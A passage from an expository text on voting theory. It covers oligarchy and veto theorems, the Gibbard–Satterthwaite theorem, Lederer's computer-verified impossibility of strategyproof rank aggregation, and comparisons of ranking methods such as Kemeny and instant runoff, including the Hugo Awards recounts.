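One rule puts one candidate above another only if every voter agrees, and otherwise declares the pair tied. If one of two voters ranks the candidates x, y, z and the other ranks them y, z, x, the rule puts y above z and ties x with both. Nobody beats x or y, so the group's choice from all three is {x, y}. The group gets the same answer if it first chooses between any two candidates and then chooses between the winner or winners and the third. The choices still violate the condition that produced a ranking, because x and z tie when y is absent, but x wins and z doesn't when y is present.

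Sen proved in 1969 that quasi-transitivity is compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions, but noted that few people would like the function he used in the proof. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard, 2014) shows that no other function is much better. Every function that meets the weakened conditions is what Gibbard calls a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the old Polish parliament, where one deputy could block a measure. Each has a unique set of voters, the oligarchs, who get their way on any pair of candidates when they all agree. If they disagree about a pair, the two candidates tie.

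A small change to the proof of Arrow's theorem in the previous section shows this. Recall that a group is decisive for x against y if x ≻ y whenever all its members prefer x to y. The proof that a group decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair used only transitivity of strict preference, so it still works. The proof that a decisive group can be reduced to one person also used transitivity between a tie and a strict preference, so it fails.

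A weaker version of that argument survives. If G and H are both decisive, so is the group of people who belong to both. To see this, use the following profile:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both G and H | x | y | z |
| Only in G | z | x | y |
| Only in H | y | z | x |
| In neither | z | y | x |

Everyone in G prefers x to y, so x ≻ y. Everyone in H prefers y to z, so y ≻ z. It follows that x ≻ z, although only the people in both groups prefer x to z. Those people are therefore decisive. (There must be some, or x would stand above z against everybody's wishes.)

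With a finite electorate, we can keep taking overlaps of decisive groups until we reach a smallest one, which is contained in all the others. Its members are the oligarchs. Suppose society ranked y above x although one oligarch preferred x to y. By IIA, the voters who preferred y to x would be decisive. This is impossible, because every decisive group includes all the oligarchs. So each oligarch can block any social ranking of two candidates that reverses their own preference.

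An oligarchy of one is a dictatorship. If all voters count equally, the oligarchy must include everyone, and the only rule left is the one that requires unanimity. On the hundred ballots for T, C and B, that rule declares a three-way tie. It would do the same if 99 of the 100 voters ranked the candidates C, T, B and the last one ranked them B, T, C.

### Ruling out only cycles

A group that only wants to choose someone can ask for even less. A relation is acyclic if no chain of strict preferences leads back to where it started, as in x ≻ y, y ≻ z, z ≻ x. Acyclicity guarantees that every finite set has at least one unbeaten candidate. If every candidate lost to another in the set, we could keep moving from each candidate to one who beats them until we met the same candidate twice, which would complete a cycle.

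Acyclicity does not guarantee path independence. Suppose x ≻ y and y ≻ z, but x and z tie. Then x is the only unbeaten candidate. But if the group first chooses between x and y, and then brings in z, the result is a tie between x and z, because y, the only candidate who beats z, has already been eliminated.

Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1972 that the weaker requirement still gives someone a veto. Ferejohn and Grether (1977), in *Some new impossibility theorems*, state the result for a function that satisfies the Pareto principle, IIA and positive responsiveness. If social preference is acyclic for every profile, then at least one voter has a veto over every pair. Whenever this voter prefers x to y, the group does not rank y above x.

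Positive responsiveness lets a single voter break a tie by switching sides. This is a natural requirement for a vote between two candidates, but it leaves very little room for ties, which give the weaker forms of social preference their freedom. A group could reasonably decide that 51 votes out of 100 are too few to put one candidate above another.

Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, drop positive responsiveness but keep acyclicity, unrestricted domain, IIA and the Pareto principle. They show that if there are more candidates than voters, some voter must be able to veto at least a certain number of pairwise decisions, which depends on the numbers of voters and candidates. As the number of candidates grows, the share of all pairs that some voter can veto approaches one.

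The assumption about numbers is important, because with more voters than candidates there is a simple way to avoid individual vetoes. With m candidates, the rule puts x above y exactly when more than (m − 1)/m of the voters prefer x to y. For three candidates and a hundred voters, this means at least 67 votes. A cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x would then have at most 33 voters against each of its three steps, or 99 objections in total. At least one voter would have to agree with all three steps, which is impossible for anyone with a consistent ranking. The same reasoning works for longer cycles and more candidates. With n voters, a single dissenter can't block a decision if n − 1 > n(m − 1)/m, which is equivalent to n > m.

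This rule treats voters equally and satisfies IIA and the Pareto principle, but it often fails to decide anything. On the hundred ballots, the largest majority is the 66 voters who prefer C to B, one short of the number needed to put C above B, so all three candidates tie. No individual has a veto, but any 34 voters together do. *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) generalises this by proving impossibility theorems about groups with vetoes, without assuming that there are more candidates than voters.

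So the results on individual vetoes matter most to small groups with many candidates, such as five people judging thirty applicants. A town with 20,000 voters and six candidates can avoid individual vetoes, but under this rule a little over a sixth of the voters can block any comparison.

### One election with a fixed list

All these theorems assume that the group must be ready to choose from many different sets of candidates. Arrow stated IIA for such choices: if each voter's ranking of the members of a set S is the same in two profiles, the group chooses the same candidates from S in both. The standard version about pairs is the case S = {x, y}.

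The impossibility disappears if the group only ever chooses from the full set A. The condition then requires only that two profiles that agree about all the candidates have the same winners. Every social choice function does this because it is a function, so the condition excludes nothing. Plurality, instant runoff and the Borda count all satisfy it. None of them has a dictator, each gives a result for every profile, and none elects a candidate when every voter prefers the same other candidate.

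The impossibility comes back if we ask for something slightly stronger. Quesada (2002), in *From social choice functions to dictatorial social welfare functions*, suggests a procedure for constructing a ranking of all the candidates from a social choice function, and then considers functions with the following property. If a defeated candidate moves to the last place on every ballot, the winner stays the same. Quesada proves that the only unanimous social welfare functions one can reconstruct from such a choice function are dictatorial. (The result needs at least three candidates, since majority vote between two has the property.)

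Plurality, instant runoff and the Borda count all lack this property. On the hundred ballots, plurality and instant runoff both elect T, but both elect C if B, who lost, moves to the bottom of every ballot. In the example with 45 and 55 voters, the Borda count elects x, but it elects y if z moves to the bottom. A Condorcet winner remains the Condorcet winner after any such change, because moving a loser down cannot hurt anyone else in a pairwise comparison, but a rule also needs a way to choose when there is no Condorcet winner.

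Suppose three voters rank x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, and a tie-breaking rule elects x. If y moves to the bottom of every ballot, two of the three voters have z first, but the function must still elect x to keep the property. Electing y or z in the original profile leads to the same problem, because each also loses to another candidate by two votes to one. So the property rules out any method that names a single winner here and also follows the majority between the other two candidates when every voter ranks the same candidate last.

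### Lying to change the winner

Arrow's conditions take the ballots as given, but a voter who prefers B to C to T may have a reason to submit a different ranking. If T and C are tied for the most first-place votes under plurality and ties go to T, that voter can elect C by ranking C first.

Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that under almost every way of choosing a winner, a voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. Let f be a social choice function that always names a single winner, and call it strategyproof if no voter can ever get a winner they like better by submitting a false ranking. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that if at least three candidates can win and f is strategyproof, then f is a dictatorship, meaning that the same voter's favourite among the possible winners is always elected.

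One proof constructs a ranking from f and applies Arrow's theorem to it. To keep things simple, assume that every candidate can win.

1. Suppose x wins, and a voter changes their ballot in a way that doesn't lift anyone from below x to above x. Then x still wins. If instead some y won, there would be two cases. If the new ballot ranks x above y, a voter who sincerely held the new ranking could get x by submitting the old one. If the new ballot ranks y above x, so did the old one, and a voter who sincerely held the old ranking could get y by submitting the new one. Either way, f would not be strategyproof.
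2. To compare x and y, move both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order of the two. One of them has to win, and we write x ≻ y if it is x. By step 1, the order of the other candidates makes no difference, so this comparison satisfies IIA.
3. To rule out cycles, move x, y and z to the top of every ballot. Whoever wins still wins, by step 1, when we push one of the other two down, and so beats each of them in a pairwise comparison. Three candidates therefore never form a cycle, and the comparisons give a ranking.
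4. This ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, so it has a dictator. If f elected w when the dictator's favourite was t, then w would still win after we moved w and t to the top, and the ranking would put w above t, which the dictator prevents. So f elects the dictator's favourite.

Quesada's property is a special case of step 1, because moving a loser to the bottom never lifts anyone above the winner. Requiring honest voting therefore restores the link between winners and rankings, even when the list of candidates never changes. The town escaped Arrow's theorem by holding a single election, but some of its voters still have a reason to lie.

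### Lying to change a ranking

It isn't obvious whether ranking all the candidates makes this problem better or worse. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem could be applied by treating each possible ranking as an "alternative", but it assumes that voters might have any preferences over the alternatives. Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, and a voter could put those six rankings in order of preference in 720 ways. If voters only care how close the result is to their own ranking, just six patterns of preference can occur, so strategyproof functions might exist.

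Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, measures closeness by swap distance, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order:

Δ(≻, ▷) = the number of pairs (x, y) with x ≻ y and y ▷ x.

A voter who ranks a, b, c therefore prefers the result b, a, c, at distance 1, to c, a, b, at distance 2. In this setting a social welfare function F always returns one strict ranking, with some rule for breaking ties. It is strategyproof if, for every voter i and all profiles P and P′ that differ only in i's ballot,

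Δ(≻ᵢ, F(P)) ≤ Δ(≻ᵢ, F(P′)).

Here ≻ᵢ is the voter's true ranking, which is the one that appears in P.

The Kemeny ranking seems a good candidate for a strategyproof method, since it has the smallest total swap distance to the ballots. Lederer gives an example with five voters and four candidates in which it fails:

| Voter | True ranking | Distance to d, a, b, c | Distance to c, d, a, b |
|---|---|---|---|
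| 1 | a, b, c, d | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | c, d, a, b | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | d, b, a, c | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | b, c, d, a | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | a, d, c, b | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 13 | 14 |

With honest ballots, the result is d, a, b, c. If voter 4 pretends to prefer c to b, the total for d, a, b, c rises to 14 and the total for c, d, a, b falls to 13. The result is then c, d, a, b, which is closer to voter 4's true ranking.

Lederer's main theorem shows that no reasonable function does better. It concerns functions that are anonymous and unanimous (meaning that they satisfy Arrow's Pareto principle). No such function is strategyproof if there are

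- five or more candidates and an even number of voters, or
- four candidates and a number of voters that is a multiple of four.

Some of the restrictions on the number of voters are necessary, because a computer search found functions that meet all the conditions for four candidates and three or five voters. For five or more candidates and any odd number of voters from three up, Lederer proves an impossibility by strengthening unanimity to require that x be ranked above y whenever all voters but one prefer x to y. The proof fixes one voter's ballot, which turns a function for an odd number of voters into one for an even number. In a large electorate the stronger condition is hardly more demanding than unanimity, and every common method satisfies it, so having an odd number of voters does not avoid the impossibility in practice.

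A separate theorem covers functions that follow pairwise majority whenever the majorities form a ranking. Lederer proves by hand that with four or more candidates no such function is strategyproof for nine voters, or for any larger number except 10, 12, 14 and 16. A computer proof establishes the same result for four candidates and three or more voters.

The hand proof uses two profiles of nine voters that differ only in one voter's ballot. In the first, that voter's true ranking is d, b, a, c. The majorities don't form a ranking in either profile, so the function could return any ranking. But changing one ballot slightly often gives a profile whose majorities do form a ranking, and there the result is fixed. By strategyproofness, the result in the original profile can't be further from the changed ballot's original ranking than the fixed result is. Five limits of this kind leave a, d, c,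 b as the only possible result in the first profile, and five others leave d, c, b, a in the second. The voter whose true ranking is d, b, a, c can therefore reduce the result's distance from that ranking from 3 to 2 by submitting the ballot from the second profile instead.

### A proof by computer

Lederer proved the main theorem with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Five candidates can be ranked in 120 ways, so two voters can produce 120² = 14,400 profiles, and the function must return one of the 120 rankings for each profile. The formula has a variable for each combination of a profile and a ranking, and that variable is true if the function returns that ranking for that profile.

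Anonymity reduces the number of profiles, because profiles that differ only in who cast which ballot count as one. Unanimity lets Lederer leave out any ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference, which reduces the number of variables. The rest of the formula requires that each profile has exactly one result, and that no two profiles have results that would reward a voter for lying. The formula has 227,880 variables and 59,445,060 clauses, and the solver took less than a minute to show that no assignment satisfies it. The solver also ruled out the case of four voters and four candidates.

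Two arguments extend these cases to larger elections. If a suitable function existed for more candidates, we could use it for five by adding the extra candidates in the same order at the bottom of every ballot and deleting them from the result. Unanimity keeps them at the bottom, so they don't affect the distances between rankings. Similarly, we could turn a function for 2k voters into one for two voters by making k copies of each ballot. If one of the two voters lies, we can switch that voter's copies to the false ballot one at a time. No switch can bring the result closer to the voter's true ranking, so all k together can't either.

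The solver's work is hard to check by hand. The shortest argument that Lederer extracted for two voters and five candidates involves about 200 profiles, runs to more than 20 pages and applies strategyproofness over 3,000 times. The case of four voters and four candidates involves thousands of profiles. Manuel Eberl and Lederer therefore verified the whole theorem, including the two extensions, in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. A reader who trusts Isabelle only has to check that the axioms are defined correctly in it.

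### Where rankings do slightly better

Athanasoglou and colleagues showed that the Kemeny ranking, with suitable tie-breaking, is strategyproof for three candidates. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies with as few as three candidates, so using the same ranking only to choose a winner creates a reason to lie.

For example, suppose one voter ranks x, y, z; two rank y, z, x; and two rank z, x, y. The rankings z, x, y and y, z, x tie for the smallest total swap distance, which is 6. Suppose the tie is broken in favor of z, x, y. If the first voter pretends to rank y, x, z, the result becomes y, z, x. The winner is now y instead of z, which is a gain for the first voter if only the winner matters to them. But both results are at distance 2 from their true ranking, so they gain nothing if they judge results by counting swaps.

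The impossibility for rankings of four or more candidates is also a little weaker than the one for winners. Every strategyproof function for choosing a winner is a dictatorship if at least three candidates can win, but Athanasoglou and colleagues found ranking functions that are unanimous and strategyproof without being dictatorial. Few electorates would want to use these functions, which don't treat all voters alike, but their existence is why Lederer's theorem needs anonymity.

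Bossert and Sprumont showed in 2014 that the Kemeny ranking also meets a weaker condition, betweenness strategyproofness, for any number of candidates. It means that no voter can, by lying, obtain a different ranking that falls between their true ranking and the honest result, which is one that keeps every pair on which those two agree. A lie can therefore never correct some pairs without reversing another that was already right. Voter 4's lie in Lederer's example does not violate the condition, because the true ranking b, c, d, a and the honest result d, a, b, c both put b above c, and the new result c, d, a, b reverses this. The guarantee is modest, but it holds whether or not voters count all pairs equally.

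### How much can a liar gain?

If every method gives somebody a reason to lie, the size of the possible gain matters. Lederer measures a voter's utility by the number of pairs on which the result agrees with their true ranking, which is at most m(m − 1)/2 for m candidates. The incentive ratio of a method is the largest factor by which any voter in any profile can multiply their utility by lying. A strategyproof method has a ratio of 1. In some markets, people can at most double their utility by misreporting their preferences to a trading mechanism, and that gain may not be worth the trouble of finding out what everyone else will report.

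| Method | Incentive ratio for m candidates, m ≥ 4 | With ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Any positional scoring rule | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| Kemeny | Between m(m − 1)/2 − m and m(m − 1)/2 | Between 35 and 45 |
| Squared Kemeny (minimises the sum of squared swap distances) | m(m − 1)/2 | 45 |
| Minimal Compromise | m − 2 | 8 |

The ratio is unbounded for positional scoring rules, such as plurality and the Borda count, because a voter who disagrees with the result on every pair can still change it by lying. Sometimes the lie gains only one pair, and the ratio is unbounded only because its denominator is zero. But with m candidates under the Borda count, such a voter can go from agreeing with the result on no pairs to agreeing on about m²/4, or roughly 25 of the 45 pairs when there are ten candidates. Under plurality the gain is never more than m − 2 pairs.

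Under the Kemeny rule, a voter who disagrees with the resulting ranking on every pair cannot gain by misreporting, because their honest ballot already counts against that ranking as much as any ballot can. The rule's ratio is high because of voters who agree with the result on very few pairs.

Minimal Compromise orders the candidates by the worst place any voter gives them, from highest to lowest. On the hundred ballots it puts C on top, because nobody ranks C last. It has the smallest ratio Lederer found, and no unanimous rule that scores candidates by how often they appear in each place can have a smaller one. But it achieves this by ignoring most of the ballots. T and B tie for the bottom because each has at least one last place. In a large electorate nearly every candidate will have one, so a tie-breaking rule would decide most of the order.

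All these ratios describe the worst profile for each method. They don't show how often voters could gain by lying, or how much they would have to know about the other ballots to do it. The Kemeny ranking may be hard to manipulate in practice despite its ratio.

### Do voters count swaps?

Lederer defends swap distance on the grounds that many applications already minimise it, which assumes that voters prefer results closer to their own rankings. This is a reasonable starting point, but a group can use swap distance to summarise its members' opinions even if none of them judges results that way. A voter who ranks a, b, c, d is supposed to be indifferent between the results b, a, c, d and a, b, d, c. But if only the first-placed candidate gets the job, anyone who supports a would prefer the second result.

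Even voter 4, who gains one pair by lying, might not be better off, depending on what the group will do with the ranking. The lie puts c first instead of d, which voter 4 likes, but it moves b, voter 4's favourite, from third place to last. Counting pairs makes sense if every pair of candidates is equally likely to be the last two available, because the share of pairs on which the result agrees with a voter is then the probability that the voter gets the one they prefer.

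Lederer discusses a more flexible measure proposed by Aziz and colleagues. For each candidate in the result, it counts the candidates below them whom the voter also ranks lower. It then multiplies the count for first place by a weight λ₁, the count for second place by λ₂, and so on, and adds up the products. If all the weights are 1, the total is the number of agreeing pairs, and Lederer's theorem applies. If λ₁ is 1 and the rest are 0, only the winner matters, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Most people who care about a ranking probably have weights in between, with higher places counting for more. It is an open question whether any such weights allow an attractive strategyproof function.

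## How is a full ranking computed, and do the methods agree?

Some ranking methods award points, and others use pairwise majorities. On the hundred ballots for T, C and B, the common methods produce three different rankings, and each candidate comes second in one of them.

### Three ways to use a scoring rule

Plurality and the Borda count are both positional scoring rules. A third one, called veto, takes a point off a candidate for every last place and ignores the rest of the ballot. There are three ways to turn any such rule into a ranking:

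- Ranking by score: compute every candidate's score once and sort the candidates from highest to lowest.
- Repeated-winner ranking: put the highest scorer first, strike that candidate from every ballot, recompute the scores, and fill the next place in the same way.
- Repeated-elimination ranking: put the lowest scorer last, strike that candidate from every ballot, recompute the scores, and fill the places from the bottom up.

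Repeated elimination with plurality scores is instant runoff, continued until every candidate has a place. With veto scores it is Coombs' method, and with Borda scores it is Baldwin's.

On the hundred ballots, plurality scores rank the candidates T, B, C. Instant runoff eliminates C first and then B, so the reverse order of elimination is also T, B, C. The repeated-winner version of plurality puts T first too, but once T is removed from the ballots, T's 40 supporters count towards C, who beats B by 66 to 34. The resulting ranking is T, C, B, and choosing instant-runoff winners repeatedly gives the same one.

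With Borda scores, all three procedures rank the candidates C, T, B. The original totals give that order. If C leaves, T beats B by 53 to 47, and if B leaves, C beats T by 60 to 40.

### Kemeny's rule

Kemeny's rule compares whole rankings instead of scoring candidates. Let N(x, y) be the number of voters who rank x above y. The agreement of a ranking is the sum of N(x, y) over all the pairs in which the ranking puts x above y. Each voter has one opinion on each pair, so

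agreement + total swap distance = n × m(m − 1)/2.

The ranking with the smallest total swap distance is therefore the one with the most agreement. For the hundred ballots there are 300 pairwise votes to agree with, and only six rankings to try:

| Ranking | Agreement | Plurality or instant-runoff method that gives it |
|---|---|---|
| C, T, B | 60 + 66 + 53 = 179 | None |
| C, B, T | 66 + 60 + 47 = 173 | None |
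| T, C, B | 40 + 53 + 66 = 159 | Repeated winners, under plurality or instant runoff |
| B, C, T | 34 + 47 + 60 = 141 | None |
| T, B, C | 53 + 40 + 34 = 127 | Plurality scores, instant-runoff elimination order |
| B, T, C | 47 + 34 + 40 = 121 | None |

The Kemeny ranking is C, T, B, the same as Borda's. It follows all three majorities, so no ranking could do better. The elimination order T, B, C comes fifth among the six possible rankings.

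### Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze

Three other methods also start from the pairwise majorities. Copeland's method ranks the candidates by how many rivals each one beats. Ranked pairs goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Schulze's method compares chains of majorities, such as x beats z and z beats y, where a chain is as strong as its smallest majority. It puts x above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest chain from y to x.

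All of these methods produce the ranking C, T, B on the hundred ballots, because the majorities there already form a ranking. If three candidates form a cycle and one majority is smaller than the other two, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny all produce the ranking that goes against only the smallest majority, while Copeland gives a three-way tie.

With four candidates the methods can disagree completely. A hundred voters can produce these majorities:

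- a beats b by 60 to 40
- b beats c and d by 59 to 41 each
- c and d beat a by 58 to 42 each
- c beats d by 51 to 49

Ranked pairs accepts a over b, then b over c and b over d. It then has to reject the majorities for c and d over a, so the result is a, b, c, d. The Kemeny ranking is b, c, d, a, which overrules only the majority for a over b. It agrees with 325 of the 600 pairwise votes, while the ranked pairs result agrees with 313. Candidate a finishes first under ranked pairs and last under Kemeny because ranked pairs never overrules a larger majority to keep smaller ones, however many there are, whereas Kemeny picks the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes in total. Schulze also puts a first. Under Copeland, b and c tie for first with two wins each.

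### Why an elimination order is a poor guide to second place

Instant runoff's elimination order puts B second on the hundred ballots because B reached the final round, which only required more first places than C. T beat B in the final round, but that round did not compare B with C.

The 40 ballots that rank T first stay with T throughout, so the count never reaches their second choices, all of which are for C. In any instant-runoff election, the second choices of voters whose favourite wins have no influence on who comes second, although they would matter most if the winner dropped out.

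### How the Hugo Awards fill the lower places

The Hugo Awards avoid this problem by using repeated-winner ranking with instant runoff. Members of the World Science Fiction Society (WSFS) give these awards each year at a convention called Worldcon. They rank six finalists and the option "No Award" in each category, and instant runoff determines the winner. The Hugo Awards' *The Voting System* explains that the administrators then remove the winner from every ballot and repeat the whole count to find second place, and so on.

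The recount is more the administrators' practice than a rule. WSFS's *Constitution of the World Science Fiction Society* (2024) requires each convention to publish the vote totals for every place, but explains only how to find the winner. None of the amendments in WSFS's *Business Passed on from Seattle 2025 to Los Angeles 2026* (2026) would change how the votes are counted, and the administrators of the 2026 awards recounted for each place as before.

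Their figures, in LAcon V's *2026 Hugo, Lodestar and Astounding Awards* (2026), include a striking case in the category for short stories.

| Story | First choices | Place by elimination order | Place after recounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In My Country | 358 | 1 | 1 |
| Laser Eyes Ain't Everything | 262 | 2 | 6 |
| Wire Mother | 236 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 Visions of the Future | 237 | 4 | 4 |
| Missing Helen | 209 | 5 | 3 |
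| Six People to Revise You | 184 | 6 | 5 |

"Laser Eyes Ain't Everything" lost the final round by 777 to 613. When the administrators removed the winner, its 358 first-choice ballots went to the next story on each ballot. "Wire Mother" gained 89 of them, "Missing Helen" 72, "10 Visions" 70 and "Six People" 56, but "Laser Eyes" gained only 40. It lost the recounts for second, third, fourth and fifth place, the last by 677 to 646 to "Six People", the first story eliminated in the original count.

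In Best Novel, by contrast, the first two novels eliminated from the original count, *A Drop of Corruption* and *The Incandescent*, finished third and second. *The Incandescent* had tied with two other novels on 357 votes, and the constitution breaks such a tie by eliminating the novel with the fewest first choices. *The Incandescent* had 302, and the other two had 303 and 307. Eliminating a different novel would have changed the elimination order, but it could have changed the recounted places only if it had also changed the winner.

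These are extreme cases. According to Seattle Worldcon's *2025 Hugo Voting Statistics* (2025), the runner-up in the final round of the original count also won second place on the recount in 14 of the 21 categories. It came third in six others and fourth in Best Poem. So that year, the elimination order and the recount gave different second places in a third of the categories.

Recounting corrects only the order below first place. On the hundred ballots, it moves C, the Condorcet winner, only from third to second.

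### How far the rankings differ in simulations

The simulations in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* measure how much the methods disagree over a large number of artificial elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters. Most of these elections come from the Mallows model, which starts with a central ranking R* and draws each ballot R independently, with probability proportional to

φ^Δ(R, R*),

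where Δ is swap distance. When φ is 0, every voter submits the central ranking, and when φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely. The simulations rescale φ to a noise level that also runs from 0 to 1. At a noise level of 0.5, an average ballot disagrees with the central ranking on a quarter of the pairs, and at 1 on half of them. There are 10,000 profiles at each of eleven noise levels.

With plurality, ranking by score and repeated elimination give similar results, while repeated-winner ranking gives quite different ones. Repeated-winner ranking is closest to the Kemeny ranking at every noise level. At a noise level of 0.5, it differs from the Kemeny ranking on only 0.4% of the 45 pairs, or less than one pair in every five elections.

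The other two plurality methods do badly when voters agree. At noise levels up to 0.3, most voters have the same favourite, and many candidates have no first places. More than half the rounds of repeated elimination then involve a tie, so random tie-breaks decide much of the ranking. Repeated-winner ranking has no such ties, because once the favourite is removed, the second choices of those who ranked it first are counted.

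The choice of procedure matters much less with Borda scores, which use every place on the ballot. All three Borda rankings stay close to the Kemeny ranking, and the share of pairs they order differently from it rises from zero to about 10% when the ballots are pure noise.

A second set of simulations places voters and candidates at random points in a space with between one and 20 dimensions, and has each voter rank the nearest candidate first. The plurality methods do worst in one dimension, even though there is a clear majority ranking there. Preferences on a line are single-peaked, so the majorities never form a cycle. Ranking by score and repeated elimination differ from the Kemeny ranking on 43% of the pairs, only slightly less than the 50% expected for two random rankings. Repeated-winner ranking differs on 27%.

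### Finding the best and avoiding the worst

The simulations also compare the methods place by place at a noise level of 0.8. The Kemeny ranking agrees most with repeated elimination near the top and with repeated-winner ranking near the bottom. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* therefore suggests using repeated elimination to identify the best candidates and repeated-winner ranking to identify the worst.

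This is probably because both procedures end with a majority vote between the last two candidates, which decides first place in repeated elimination and last place in repeated-winner ranking. The places that each procedure fills first depend on scores calculated while many candidates remain, when other candidates can distort the comparison.

The stylised American election from the first section shows this well, although it uses Borda scores, for which the differences are usually small:

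| Method | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Borda scores | Bush, Gore, Buchanan, Nader |
| Borda, repeated winners | Bush, Gore, Nader, Buchanan |
| Borda, repeated elimination | Gore, Bush, Buchanan, Nader |
| Kemeny | Gore, Bush, Nader, Buchanan |

Repeated elimination gets the top two in the Kemeny order and the bottom two the wrong way round, and repeated-winner ranking does the reverse.

Borda scores guarantee part of this pattern. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes against each of the m − 1 rivals, so its Borda score is above the average, n(m − 1)/2. It therefore never has the lowest score, and repeated elimination never removes it. Similarly, a candidate who loses to every rival always scores below average, so never has the highest score and finishes last under repeated-winner ranking.

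The advice has limits. "Best" here means best according to Kemeny, which is a reasonable standard for the Mallows model because the Kemeny ranking is the most probable central ranking given the ballots. But that model assumes a single consensus with random noise around it. This assumption doesn't fit an electorate with two opposing camps and a compromise candidate, where instant runoff can get first place wrong as well as second.

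### What the Kemeny ranking costs to compute

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. An algorithm that was fast for every profile would also give fast algorithms for a large class of famously difficult problems, and nobody knows one. Checking a Kemeny ranking is also hard, unlike checking a completed sudoku, because it means establishing that no other ranking is better. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra showed in 2021 that this check is coNP-hard, so in general there is probably no short proof that an outsider could verify quickly. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* treats this as a serious objection to using Kemeny's rule in a democracy, since third parties couldn't easily audit the result.

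The objection is much weaker when there are few candidates. The number of voters hardly matters, because one pass through the ballots gives all the figures N(x, y). Six candidates can be ranked in only 720 ways, and a computer can check them all. Ten can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, but 20 can be ranked in more than two billion billion.

There is a faster way than trying every ranking. Let A(S) be the highest agreement that any ranking of the candidates in a set S can reach. Some candidate y has to come last in S, with all the others above, so

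A(S) = max over y in S of [A(S∖{y}) + Σ N(x, y)],

where the sum covers every other x in S. Starting from A(∅) = 0, a program can work up from small sets to large ones and keep track of who came last each time. It has to consider 2^m sets, which is 1,024 for ten candidates, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30. So 20 candidates are easy for a laptop, 30 need a lot of memory, and 40 are impractical by this method.

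Many larger cases are still manageable. If every candidate in one group beats every candidate outside it, the Kemeny ranking puts the whole group on top, because moving its members up without changing the order within either group can only increase agreement with the voters. A program can therefore rank the two groups separately. It needs to search only among candidates connected by overlapping cycles, and if there are no cycles or ties, it can simply sort the candidates by pairwise majority.

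A university ranking thousands of applicants may have to settle for an approximation. Ranking by Borda score always gives a total swap distance of at most five times the minimum. This guarantee excludes bad rankings only when the voters largely agree. On the hundred ballots, even the worst ranking, B, T, C, has a distance of 179, only about one and a half times the minimum of 121.

### Does a ranking cost more than a winner?

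Most methods need little extra computation to rank all the candidates. A scoring rule has to compute every candidate's total to find the highest, and sorting the totals takes almost no further work. In an elimination method, the count that finds the winner also produces the full elimination order.

Instant runoff with m candidates takes at most m − 1 rounds to find a winner, but ranking them all by repeated winners, with a full recount for every place, takes up to m(m − 1)/2. With six finalists and "No Award", the Hugo administrators face up to 21 rounds per category instead of six. Doing this by hand is slow, so most recent administrators have used a computer program.

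Under Kemeny's rule, finding the full ranking is hard, and finding only the winner is not fundamentally easier. Removing the first-placed candidate from a Kemeny ranking leaves a Kemeny ranking of the others (this is half of the condition called local independence). A fast way to find the winner would therefore give the full ranking after m − 1 repetitions.

### Ties

Repeated methods are easy to run if somebody breaks each tie as it comes up, but how a single tie is broken can decide whether a candidate finishes first or last. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* gives an example with seven voters, three of whom rank a, b, c, while two rank b, c, a and two rank c, b, a. Under instant runoff, b and c tie for elimination with two first places each. If c is eliminated, b beats a by four to three and the ranking is b, a, c. If b is eliminated instead, the ranking is c, a, b.

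A losing candidate could reasonably ask whether breaking the ties differently would have made them the winner. Answering this is NP-hard for instant runoff, Coombs and Baldwin. For repeated-winner ranking, it is easy to determine the winner but NP-hard to determine whether some way of breaking the ties would have put a candidate in the top k places.

The proof for instant runoff uses ties to represent the variables of a logical formula. Each variable has two candidates, one for "true" and one for "false", and all of them tie for the fewest first places, with 64 each. When one member of a pair goes out, 60 of its ballots pass to the other, who is then safe for many rounds. So exactly one member of each pair goes out early, and v variables allow 2^v combinations. Each clause of the formula also has a candidate, who starts with 98 first places and gains at least two if the early eliminations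 make that clause true. Two more candidates, w and d, have 99 and 100. If every clause is true, w goes out next and passes 99 ballots to d, who goes on to win. If some clause is false, its candidate goes out before w and passes 98 ballots to w, and d can no longer win. Deciding whether d can win therefore means deciding whether any combination makes the whole formula true.

As with Kemeny, the problem is manageable when there are few candidates. A program can go through the sets of candidates and mark each set that could be exactly the candidates eliminated by some stage. Ten candidates again mean at most 1,024 sets, so an election office can list every possible result. Under instant runoff, having few voters also helps, because n voters can give first places to at most n candidates and the rest are eliminated immediately. Under Baldwin's method, the problem is NP-hard even with only eight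 voters, so a panel of eight ranking several hundred applicants might be unable to tell a rejected applicant whether a different tie-break would have put them first.

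## Does the order hold when a candidate withdraws?

On the hundred ballots for T, C and B, plurality and instant runoff both put B second, although C would beat B by 66 to 34 if T withdrew. A group that used either ranking to replace T would pick B, even though about two thirds of its members prefer C.

Ideally, a recount would keep the remaining candidates in the same order whoever withdrew, but no reasonable social welfare function can guarantee this. If one did, we could remove everyone except x and y, and their order in the full ranking would have to match the result of a vote between those two alone. The function would then satisfy Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which his theorem shows no reasonable function can do. A weaker guarantee is possible if it covers only withdrawals from the top or bottom of the ranking.

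### Local independence and its two halves

Let t be the first candidate in the ranking F(P) and l the last, and let P|X again stand for the profile with every candidate outside X struck out. Local independence combines two requirements:

- Independence at the top: F(P|A∖{t}) is F(P) with t deleted.
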